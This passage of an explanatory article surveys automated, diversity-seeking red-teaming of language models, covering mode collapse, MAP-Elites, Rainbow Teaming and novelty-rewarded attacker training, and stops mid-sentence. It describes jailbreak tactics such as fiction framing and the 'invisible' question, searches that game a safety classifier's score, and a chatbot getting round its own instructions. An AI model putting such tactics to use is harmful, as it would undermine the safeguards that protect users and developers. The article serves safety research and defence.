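# Diversity-seeking and open-ended automated red-teaming of AI models

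## What is diversity-seeking red-teaming?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to simulations the United States military used in the 1960s to try to anticipate Soviet threats. AI developers have since adopted it for language models, the programs behind chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure, a definition that *STAR* (2024) adopts.

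The faults include insulting the user, reciting somebody's private data, and giving help that the chatbot's safety training should make it refuse. An input that causes a chatbot to give such help is called a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides hostile instructions in material, such as a web page or an e-mail, that the model reads while doing a task for somebody else.

Automated red-teaming uses software to search for inputs that make a model fail. Diversity-seeking red-teaming looks for a large set of failures that differ from one another, ideally covering every way the model can go wrong, rather than just the strongest attack. A developer who receives ten thousand versions of one trick learns of only one fault. Variety also matters when the attacks are used for training, because an attacker that repeats itself gives the defending model only a narrow range of failures to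 learn from, as Tava (2026) points out in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*.

### Attacker, target and judge

Red-teaming runs in a loop in which an attacker writes an input, the model under test (the target) answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a failure. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, define the attacker as a probability distribution p(x) over inputs x, the target as a distribution p(y|x) over outputs y, and the judge as a function r(x, y) that scores the pair. The attacker may be a person, a search algorithm or an attacker model, which is a language model that writes inputs meant to make the target fail. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or a few lines of code. For example, Perez and colleagues detected US Social Security numbers by matching their format. In most automated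 methods, the verdict goes back to the attacker and influences what it tries next.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as failures of the target. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn that a rate measured in one session may not be reproduced in the next, and that it is misleading when the inputs do not suit the application. A banking chatbot, for example, needs to be tested with banking questions.

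The judge's errors also carry over into the results. Perez and colleagues found that their classifier marked the attacker's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the target's replies. The hostile party always spoke first in the training conversations, so the classifier was biased toward marking opening lines as offensive. Adding "Hello" before each question cut the number marked offensive by a factor of 3.5.

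### What people do well, and where they run out

Human testers can notice things that nobody asked them to look for. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes campaigns that draw on outside experts in fields such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and regional politics. Some campaigns test for known policy violations, while others explore areas that no policy clearly covers, and the company then has to decide whether the findings call for a new rule. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). These attacks elicited offensive language as well as subtler replies that were unethical but not violent, which a filter for bad words would miss.

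People also adapt to the system they are testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, describes this as a key advantage of red-teaming over benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed tasks.

Time and money limit manual red-teaming. Srivastava and colleagues, whose review leans towards cybersecurity, describe it as slow, costly and hard to repeat often, and add that it can be inconsistent and miss some routes of attack. Perez and colleagues similarly found that paying annotators was effective in earlier studies, but expensive enough to limit both the number and variety of failures discovered.

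Developers can also fail to imagine some kinds of abuse. Perez and colleagues cite as a warning Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Hostile users got it to post racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down within 16 hours. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted to "a critical oversight" for this one.

### How one model attacked another

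Perez and colleagues, at DeepMind and New York University, used a language model to write the attacks. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was Gopher with a different prompt. As a judge, they trained a much smaller version of Gopher to recognise offensive language, using conversations in which people were paid to try to provoke chatbots.

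They generated questions in four ways. The first and simplest was to prompt the attacker for a list of questions to ask someone, with no hint of hostility, and sample half a million of them. The target replied offensively to 18,444. Second, they added successful questions to the prompt as examples. Third, they fine-tuned the attacker on successful questions. Fourth, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and receives a numerical reward. The reward was larger the more likely the judge rated the target's reply to be offensive.

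| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Prompt with successful examples | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty (α = 0.4) | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty (α = 0.35) | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty (α = 0.3) | 42.3% | 23.3% |
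| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 69.1% |

The right-hand column shows the share of three-word sequences in the questions that are unique, which is a rough measure of variety. As the attacker improves, its questions become more alike. Under the weakest penalty, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, which tended to produce unsavoury replies.

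Mode collapse is the tendency of a trained attacker to repeat one successful attack. It happens because reinforcement learning pushes up the expected reward, which is an average over the questions the attacker asks. Suppose three questions succeed 10%, 20% and 45% of the time. An attacker that asks them equally often succeeds 25% of the time, while one that asks only the best question succeeds 45% of the time. Since an average cannot exceed its largest value, variety doesn't increase the expected reward unless the training objective explicitly rewards it.

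Perez and colleagues anticipated this collapse and added a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their training minimised α × (penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss). The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker's current next-word probabilities and its original ones, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate but cut variety by more than half. At 0.4 the questions were about as hard and as varied as the human ones, so collapse is avoidable. But this kind of penalty only keeps the attacker close to its starting point and doesn't push it towards anything new.

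The problem also occurs in models newer than those of 2022. Tava used Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters, to attack a small target, Phi-4-mini, and rewarded the attacker only for success. The target was trained throughout to refuse the attacks. To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into a vector and took the average distance between attacks on the same harmful request. By the last check, that distance had fallen by 37% to 39% in each of three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the original target, without the refusal training, rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

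The share of successful attacks that framed the request as fiction or a thought experiment grew from 14% early in training to 63% late in training, although the runs varied considerably and one ended at 32%. At the last checkpoint, only 13% to 21% of attacks were near-copies of another attack, so attacks can still vary in wording while using fewer tactics.

The study is small and tests only one training recipe. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which can make the statistics look stronger than they should. Longer attacks also look more alike on this measure, and comparing attacks of similar length reduces the loss to around 30%.

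### Behaviour space and coverage

To tell whether an attacker has narrowed, researchers first need to define the range of things it could have done. They do this by choosing descriptors, which are measurable features that distinguish inputs or behaviours, such as the topic of a request or the tactic behind it. All the combinations of descriptor values make up the behaviour space, and coverage is the share of that space that testing has reached. For example, Tava sorts attacks into seven tactics, and combining these with ten topics gives a space of 70 cells. An attacker that succeeds five thousand times, on all ten topics but always using the fiction tactic, has covered ten cells, or about 14%.

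Coverage depends on how researchers divide up the space of possible failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the number of threat categories, out of six chosen beforehand, in which the search has produced at least one result. The paper scores novelty separately, as distance from known examples and public benchmark patterns. Under this definition of coverage, a vulnerability outside the six categories adds nothing, however serious it is.

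Three approaches try to keep the search wide:

- Quality-diversity search, the idea behind the algorithm MAP-Elites and its red-teaming descendant Rainbow Teaming, keeps an archive of the best input found for each region of the behaviour space and works to fill the gaps.
- Novelty rewards pay an attacker model, during training, for differing from its own past attempts as well as for succeeding.
- Generated populations of scenarios start from a model that writes many test situations, from which the search keeps and alters the most revealing; the same approach can look for misaligned propensities, bad behaviour that a model shows without anyone tricking it.

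Researchers call a search of any of these kinds open-ended if it has no fixed end point and is meant to keep producing new things.

### Three grades of novelty

A new attack can be a variant of a known one or belong to a different family. Suppose a publisher's chatbot answers questions about its detective novels and has instructions never to give away an ending. A tester gets the ending by asking for a bedtime story in which the detective explains the case. If the tester moves the story to a submarine and it works again, that is an attack variant, a new wording or setting of a known tactic. Asking for the last chapter as a crossword puzzle belongs to another attack family, because the tactic is now a change of format, which many different inputs could share.

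The chatbot recommends a sequel that nobody has written, and the testers have a category for spoilers but none for made-up books. Recommending made-up books is a failure class, meaning a kind of bad behaviour, or a cause of it, that the existing categories do not contain.

A search can produce millions of variants that all belong to the same family. New classes of failure are the hardest to find, because the judge detects only the failures it checks for. A judge that checks for spoilers will accept an answer about a sequel that doesn't exist, just as a hate speech classifier, in Perez and colleagues' example, will not detect misinformation.

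### The dispute

People disagree about whether automated search finds anything its designers could not have found themselves. Some think it reaches failures that humans would not think of, while others think it only rearranges the prompts, categories and judge its designers supplied.

Early evidence suggests that automated red-teaming can find failures that human testers miss. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases in the target chatbot's replies that were most often associated with offensiveness, and 37 of them appeared nowhere in the human-made collection of hostile conversations. Some 36% of the questions people wrote were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the plainly prompted attacker, which drew bad replies mostly with innocent questions. When the team read the transcripts, they also noticed the chatbot getting around its own instructions in creative ways, which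 their judge had no label for. This last finding seems the most interesting of the three, since a new phrase may be only a variant of a known failure, although it took people to recognise it.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) asked human participants to draw toxic replies from a model. None got a reply that the judge gave more than a 0.5 probability of being toxic, and the paper concludes that automation finds effective test cases that humans might overlook. However, one of the automated successes is a question about whether a cat is a good friend. The model politely replied that cats are not sentient and so cannot be friends with humans, and the judge put the probability of toxicity at 0.99. It is hard to see anything toxic in that reply, so the search had found a flaw in the judge.

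The strongest recent claim comes from *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an attacker model trained at scale through self-play. On a public collection of prompt-injection tests, the model had a higher average success rate than the human red-teamers who wrote the original attacks, though its developers say this does not make it universally better than people. The comparison replaced only the attacks and kept the human-designed test environments, so it measured the model's success only in situations that people had thought up. The developers also report strong diversity between attempts, based on their own reading of the attacks.

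Sceptics can point to OpenAI's admission in 2024 that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work. They can also point to the earlier work of Perez and colleagues. In one striking result, the chatbot gave out a hospital's telephone number as its own, but the team had prompted the attacker for questions about phone numbers and had written the pattern that detects the numbers. In another experiment, the attacker generated 10,000 names of groups of people to see which ones the chatbot spoke of offensively, and white men were among the worst treated. The team had drawn its examples from a list of 31 groups that included both "white people" and "men". Even so, most people would not have guessed in advance that the chatbot would be harsher on majorities than on minorities.

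### When the search finds nothing

The dispute affects how to interpret a red-teaming exercise that finds no risks. Bengio and colleagues write that such a result does not imply that the risks are low. Earlier work shows that bugs often escape detection, particularly when testers have little access or few resources. Results also vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and whether the model can use tools. Some researchers doubt that red-teaming gives reproducible results at all.

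If no test case draws out harm, Perez and colleagues write, that is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested. When they had the attacker ask a chatbot about home addresses, only one reply contained an address, apparently made up, and they concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out real ones. The questions all came from one short prompt, and some drifted off topic, such as to whether the chatbot lived in a wooden house. They detected addresses with a pattern that matched only a number followed by some text and the name of a city from a list of 20,000, so it would have missed any address given without a city.

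## How does quality-diversity search work?

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, a field in which programs improve a set of candidate solutions by copying the better ones with random changes. Much as in mode collapse, the candidates tend to settle early on one or a few good designs, and then progress stops. Researchers developed remedies, often using simulated robots, and red-teamers later adopted them.

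### Rewarding difference instead of progress

An ordinary search scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal and keeps the closest. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that this scoring can lead the search into a dead end. They give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck, so a search that rewards only pulling apart never finds the way out. They call such problems deceptive. A maze can be deceptive too, because a robot that earns points for ending near the exit may settle in a blind alley separated from the exit by a wall.

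Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving unlike earlier ones. It keeps a record of past behaviours and measures how crowded the record is around the new one. *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty search with objective-based search, defines the score as the mean distance to the nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

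Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are the k recorded behaviours closest to it, and the researcher picks k by experiment. Suppose k is 3 and a robot's behaviour is the spot where it stops. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from the three nearest recorded spots scores 2, while one whose distances are 6, 7 and 8 metres scores 7, even if it is further from the exit.

This differs from random wandering. A robot can bump into the same wall in thousands of ways, but these all count as one behaviour, which soon stops earning a reward. Once the search has run through the simple behaviours, only more complicated ones, such as finding a way round a corner, earn a reward.

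Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in a two-dimensional maze. Novelty search reached the exit after significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded getting closer to it. In their first tests, on harder mazes, the goal-driven search almost always failed, while novelty search succeeded in nearly every attempt. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked further than those from a search that rewarded walking. They add that it does not solve every problem.

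Red-teamers need inputs that differ from one another and also make the target fail. A search for novelty alone could produce endless different questions, all of which the target handles well.

### MAP-Elites, step by step

Adding a reward for success to the reward for difference doesn't solve the problem by itself. If every candidate competes on one scale, the types that naturally score high push out the rest. Lehman and Stanley compared this to making butterflies and bacteria race against bears and badgers, and proposed that each candidate should compete only with others like it. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, turned that idea into a simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites, which works as follows:

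1. Choose a measure of performance and a few descriptors. For robots, performance might be speed, and the descriptors height and weight.
2. Divide each descriptor into intervals or categories, so that their combinations form a grid of cells.
3. Generate some random candidates, measure them and put each in its cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a copy of its occupant with a random change, called a mutation.
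5. Measure the copy's performance and its descriptors, which determine the cell it belongs to.
6. If that cell is empty, or the copy performs better than the occupant, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the time or computing budget runs out.

The archive is the grid together with the robots in it. A slow, heavy robot stays in the archive until the search finds a faster one of the same height and weight. Under the same rule, a very successful attack can take over its own cell but cannot replace different attacks in other cells.

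Solutions in one cell can also lead to better solutions in others. Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", with a grid of 512 by 512 cells. They ran it 20 times and compared it with random sampling, a conventional evolutionary algorithm and novelty search with local competition. MAP-Elites filled more cells than any of them, and with better networks. Its best network also beat the best one found by the conventional algorithm, which optimises only for performance.

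Mouret and Clune explain this by tracing the ancestors of the best networks. Parents were usually fairly close to their offspring on the grid, but over many generations lineages passed through many distant regions. A mediocre solution in one cell can therefore lead to an excellent one elsewhere. They released the paper as an early draft and planned to redo all the experiments, so the exact numbers are provisional.

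An empty cell may mean that nothing with that combination of features can exist, or that the search has failed to find it, and the archive alone cannot show which. MAP-Elites also needs a great many evaluations. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, add that the best solutions in different cells probably have similar designs, because solutions can behave very differently without being designed very differently. A grid full of attacks could likewise contain only small variations on a single attack.

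### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Their grid has two descriptors with ten values each. The risk category is the kind of harm the attack aims at, such as fraud or self-harm, and the attack style is the tactic, such as role play, slang or emotional manipulation. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. A language model writes the first prompts from scratch, and then the search repeats these steps:

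1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random as the parent, and pick a different cell as the destination.
2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the parent to fit the destination's risk category, and then rewrite the result in the destination's attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. Send the new prompt to the target.
5. Have a judge compare the target's response with its response to the prompt already in the destination cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful response stays.

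MAP-Elites makes a random change and then measures which cell the result belongs in. Rainbow Teaming can choose the cell first because a language model follows instructions about topic and style. This lets the search concentrate on cells whose current prompts are weak. The probability of choosing a cell falls exponentially as its score rises, with a setting that makes a cell scoring 0.2 come up about 1,100 times as often as one scoring 0.9. However, no classifier checks that a new prompt fits its cell, so a prompt in the slang column may contain little slang.

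The similarity filter uses BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. It discards a new prompt that scores above 0.6 against its parent, which removes about 24% of the mutator's output.

The judge, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, sees only the two responses, not the prompts behind them. It votes several times, with the order of the responses swapped, and the majority decides. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores because language models' judgments match people's more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. Scores also have a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, no other prompt can beat it and the search in that cell stops.

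### Two rounds on a trivia grid

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the method to find general-knowledge questions that the smallest Llama 2 chat model answers wrongly. The largest Llama 2 chat model answers the same question, and the judge decides whether the larger model's answer is better. If it is, and the question is factual, the question enters the archive with a score of 1. Otherwise, the search discards the question if its cell is occupied. If the cell is empty, the question gets a score of 0.1 so that later rounds can build on it.

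The real grid had three descriptors: topic, question word and length. The grid below has two topics and two question words. The *Moby-Dick* question and its wrong answer come from the experiment, and the rest is invented to show the procedure.

| Cell | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, "what" | Ship in *Moby-Dick* (1) | Ship in *Moby-Dick* (1) | Ship in *Moby-Dick* (1) |
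| Arts, "when" | empty | empty | empty |
| Nature, "what" | empty | Largest whale (0.1) | Largest whale (0.1) |
| Nature, "when" | Bears' hibernation (0.1) | Bears' hibernation (0.1) | Whaling ban (1) |

The archive starts with two questions. One asks for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*. The target answers "USS Enterprise" and the larger model answers "Pequod", so the question scores 1. The other is about when bears hibernate, and it scores only 0.1 because both models correctly answer "winter".

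In round 1, the search picks the *Moby-Dick* question as the parent and the empty cell for nature and "what" as the destination. The question word already fits, so the mutator changes only the topic and produces "What is the largest species of whale?" The new question passes the filter because it shares few words with its parent. Both models answer "blue whale", which means the target has not failed. The cell is empty, though, so the search adds the question with a score of 0.1.

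In round 2, the whale question is the parent, and the destination is the cell for nature and "when". The mutator keeps the topic and changes the question word, producing "When did the international ban on commercial whaling take effect?" The target outputs 1946, and the larger model correctly outputs 1986. The new question scores 1 and replaces the one about bears.

Three of the four cells are now filled, two of them with questions that the target gets wrong. A question about a novel led to the whale question, which the target answered correctly, and the whale question led to the whaling question. A search that kept only questions that the target got wrong would have discarded the whale question and could not have reached the whaling question by this route.

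In the actual experiment, the questions in the archive had a mean score of 0.91, compared with 0.79 for a version of the search that wrote every question from scratch. That version also left 10% of the cells empty, mostly those for short questions. An answer counted as "wrong" if the judge ranked it below the larger model's answer, and the larger model can also be mistaken.

### Results on language models

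The main experiments targeted four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, Mistral 7B, and Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned Llama 2. After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the archive successful against each of the two Llama models and 98% against each of the other two. Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters were no safer, with success rates of 90% or more.

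These rates count only the prompts left in the archive at the end and exclude the many candidates that failed during the search. A rate of 92% means that the search found a working attack for about 92 of the 100 cells.

The result also depends on the judge and on the target's setup. On 100 sample responses, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 81% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (83%). But in a search for attacks on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 specific harmful behaviours, one classifier counted 66 successes among 1,000 prompts and another counted 8. PAIR, an older method, had 14 and 1 on the same classifiers when given the same mutator. In the cybersecurity experiments, the automatic judge marked every prompt in the archive as successful, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%. Adding a standing instruction to be safe cut the success rate against Llama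 2-chat 7B from 92% to 51%, as judged by GPT-4, but also made the model refuse some harmless questions.

### What each part contributes

Samvelyan and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed or replaced. One version wrote new prompts from scratch instead of building on the archive, and another mutated each prompt only within its own cell. Both had lower success rates than the full method, which supports Mouret and Clune's account of stepping stones.

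Without the similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap among the prompts in a collection, rose from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. The search had found a highly effective prompt and reused it in many cells with a few words changed, so the grid was full even though its prompts shared a single recipe. This is roughly what Vassiliades and Mouret's argument about elites would suggest.

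The last of these experiments replaced the pairwise judge with a score from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The success rate rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, because the search had learned to raise the classifier's score rather than to draw out worse responses. It also soon reached the maximum score and almost stopped updating the archive, while the version with the pairwise judge kept finding improvements.

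### Transfer and fine-tuning

An attack that works on several models probably exploits a weakness they share. Samvelyan and colleagues sent the prompts from each archive to the other models and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model answered every prompt four times, and an attack counted as successful if Llama Guard marked any of the answers unsafe.

| Prompts found on | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
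|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, prompts kept about half their success rate when tried on another model. Prompts found by searching against the safer Llama models transferred fairly well, while those found against Mistral hardly worked on Llama 2. A search against a weak target evidently stops improving its attacks before they can work on a stronger one.

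The team then ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave 1,500 prompts, and fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,200 of them. On the 300 held-out prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, as judged by GPT-4. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

A new Rainbow Teaming search against the fine-tuned model, however, still reached a success rate of 39%. The held-back prompts resembled the training prompts because both came from the same kind of search against the original model. The new search could adapt to the fine-tuned model, so 39% is the better estimate of how vulnerable that model remained.

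### RainbowPlus: more prompts in each cell

A 100-cell grid that keeps one prompt per cell can return at most 100 prompts, however long the search runs. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell keep every prompt that scores above 0.6. The score is the probability that a small version of Llama Guard assigns to the response being unsafe. It replaces the pairwise judge, which would be slow because it would have to compare each new prompt with every prompt already in the cell. The mutator also writes 20 candidates in each iteration.

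Against Mistral's Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus returned 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The version of RainbowPlus that produced them had a success rate of 87.39%, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues report the prompt count beside a higher rate of 95.55% on the same data, but that rate comes from a version that keeps only the best prompt in each cell.

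The baseline did much worse here than in the original experiments. On one dataset it succeeded only 2.84% of the time against Google's Gemma 2 9B, while RainbowPlus succeeded 89.04% of the time. Dang and colleagues ran both methods for 1,000 iterations, half as many as in the original experiments, and used a mutator with 3 billion parameters, while Samvelyan and colleagues used one with 70 billion. Some of the gap may therefore come from a weak baseline.

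Dang and colleagues measured variety only for the version with one prompt per cell, because the calculation is too slow for thousands of prompts. That version was about as varied as Rainbow Teaming, and keeping a hundred times more prompts does not necessarily make the collection a hundred times more varied. Going back to scores is also risky, given what happened when Samvelyan and colleagues tried them. Llama Guard scored prompts during the search, and a larger version of it gave the final verdict, so prompts that exploit a quirk of the classifier could pass both.

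RainbowPlus worked less well against commercial models than open ones. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, it succeeded on at least 79% of requests against each of ten open models, but on 29% against OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and 6% against GPT-4.1 Nano.

### Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming: evolving the attackers

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) kept the grid but used it to train attacker models, which can keep writing new attacks after the search ends. The grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, for a total of 154 cells, and the method trains four attackers at once.

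In each training step, the method picks a cell and instructs an attacker to write a prompt for that cell's risk category and style. Judges then estimate the probabilities that the target's response is unsafe, that the response falls in the risk category, and that the prompt uses the style. The reward is the product of the three probabilities, averaged over the target's possible responses. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a reward of 0.36. If the attacker reuses a tactic that belongs to another cell, the last probability might drop to 0.05 and the reward to 0.036, however harmful the response. This removes most of the incentive for mode collapse.

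Each attacker specialises in some of the styles. Every 400 steps, each attacker in turn gets the unassigned style it already produces most often. The attackers also learn from an archive that keeps many earlier prompts per cell, and they draw on the more successful prompts more often.

Wang and colleagues report coverage and the QD-score, the sum of the best scores in all the cells. The trivia grid above ends with a QD-score of 2.1 out of a possible 4, while their maximum is 154. The table gives the QD-score with coverage in brackets. Ruby Teaming is a variant of Rainbow Teaming that adds a memory of past successes. GFlowNets trains an attacker to produce each prompt with a frequency proportional to its reward.

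| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

Wang and colleagues report improvements of 25.97% in QD-score and 27.63% in coverage over the best earlier methods. These figures match the average relative gains over GFlowNets, and coverage rose by 18 to 23 percentage points. The QD-score per filled cell is about 0.7 for both their method and GFlowNets on Llama 3.1, and the two are also close on the other models. The attacks were therefore about as strong as before, and the gain came almost entirely from filling more cells.

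Rainbow Teaming filled every cell of its own grid but only 40% to 66% of this one. This may be partly because judges assigned each prompt to a cell here, whereas Rainbow Teaming puts a prompt in the cell the mutator was asked to write for. The larger grid, different targets and different starting data may explain the rest.

The comparison also favours the new method because its attackers were rewarded for landing in the cells that the metric counts, and the same judges were used in training and testing. Wang and colleagues checked this by relabelling the attack styles with Qwen3.6-35B, a model not used in training. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming's scores fell to 96.2, 91.9 and 117.4 but stayed well ahead of GFlowNets on all three targets. The check reused the original harmfulness scores and list of styles, so it only rules out a quirk in the original judge's style labels as the explanation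 for the lead.

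## How are attacker models trained to find varied attacks?

Quality-diversity search keeps attacks varied by sorting them into cells that people define beforehand. Other researchers train an attacker model with reinforcement learning, without predefined cells, and try to prevent mode collapse by changing the attacker's reward, how it learns, or how the target responds. The methods vary in whether they encourage differences in wording, tactic or failure class.

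### Why the usual reward leads to one attack

Researchers usually train the attacker to maximise

average of R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the attacker and R(y) is the judge's score for the target's reply y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler penalty that Perez and colleagues used to keep the attacker close to π_ref, the ordinary language model it started as. β sets the weight of the penalty.

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write out the ideal solution to this problem. A perfect attacker would produce each prompt x with a probability proportional to

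π_ref(x) × exp(R(x) / β)

Suppose two equally natural prompts score 0.9 and 0.6. If β is 1, the ideal attacker writes the higher-scoring prompt only 1.35 times as often as the other, and it hardly differs from the model it started as. If β is 0.1, it writes the higher-scoring prompt 20 times as often. If β is 0.01, the ratio is about ten trillion, so the attacker almost never writes the other prompt.

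Training tends to end in repetition even at a middle value of β, which ought to give a useful mixture, because the thousandth copy of a successful attack gets the same reward as the first. The attacker also learns mainly from prompts it has just written, so after an early success it writes more of the same and tries fewer alternatives. The MIT paper *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* tested several values of β and found none that gave both variety and success. Making the attacker choose its words more randomly helped a little.

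In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used plain reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The attacker collapsed into writing almost identical prompts. These worked 98% of the time on Gemma 2B, but on only one of the ten other models tested.

### Rewarding novelty

The MIT team's remedy was to add three terms to the usual reward:

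average of [R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E × log π(x) + λ₁ × B_SelfBLEU(x) + λ₂ × B_Cos(x)]

The three λs are weights that the researchers choose. The term with log π(x) is the entropy bonus. π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and the bonus grows as that probability falls. A prompt with a probability of one in ten gets a bonus of 2.3 × λ_E, while one with a probability of one in a million gets 13.8 × λ_E.

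A random attacker can still keep drawing on the same small stock of prompts. The two B terms therefore compare each new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written during training. B_SelfBLEU is the negative of the overlap in word sequences. B_Cos is the negative of the total similarity in meaning, measured by converting each sentence into a vector, called an embedding, and comparing the angles between vectors. "Is a cat a good friend?" and "Do kittens make nice companions?" share no word sequences, so they have no overlap under B_SelfBLEU, but their similarity under B_Cos should be high.

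Novelty search also keeps a record of the past, but Lehman and Stanley compared what their robots did, whereas the B terms compare only the prompts. So a prompt can earn the novelty reward even if the target fails in the same way as before.

In the first experiment, both attacker and target were GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 137 million parameters. The attacker added a few words to the start of a film review to make the target continue it with something toxic. Training with novelty rewards produced about as many successful attacks as plain reinforcement learning, and the attacks were more varied. Against two instruction-following models, the attacker trained with novelty rewards also succeeded more often, probably because exploring helped it find attacks it would otherwise have missed. The entropy bonus alone did little. The word-overlap reward increased variety in both wording and meaning,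 and all three terms together produced the most variety.

The team also tried a method that rewards varied replies from the target. It didn't make the prompts more varied, because the attacker could stick to known prompts that drew different replies. But the team measured only the variety of the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show which method found more kinds of failure.

The most striking result was against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its developers had reported no toxic replies on a standard test, but the MIT team found 196 prompts that their judge counted as successes. The examples they print are no more convincing than the reply about cats and friendship. In one, the model only denies that college football is a real activity. Lee and colleagues later ran the novelty method against the same model with Llama Guard as the judge, and no prompt scored above 0.2. The set-ups differed,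 but many of the 196 successes were probably mistakes by the MIT team's judge.

Novelty rewards mostly encourage differences of wording and subject. In the example of the publisher's chatbot, moving the bedtime story to a submarine would earn a reward even though the tactic is the same. When Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the method at OpenAI for *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, the attacks seemed diverse by their measures but were "fairly uniform to the human eye".

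### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues trained their attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which samples prompts in proportion to their reward. If the three questions in the earlier example were equally natural and had judge's scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, a GFlowNet attacker would ask them 13%, 27% and 60% of the time. Its average score would be 0.34, compared with 0.45 for an attacker that always asked the third question, so it accepts a lower average score in exchange for variety.

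They define the reward of a prompt as

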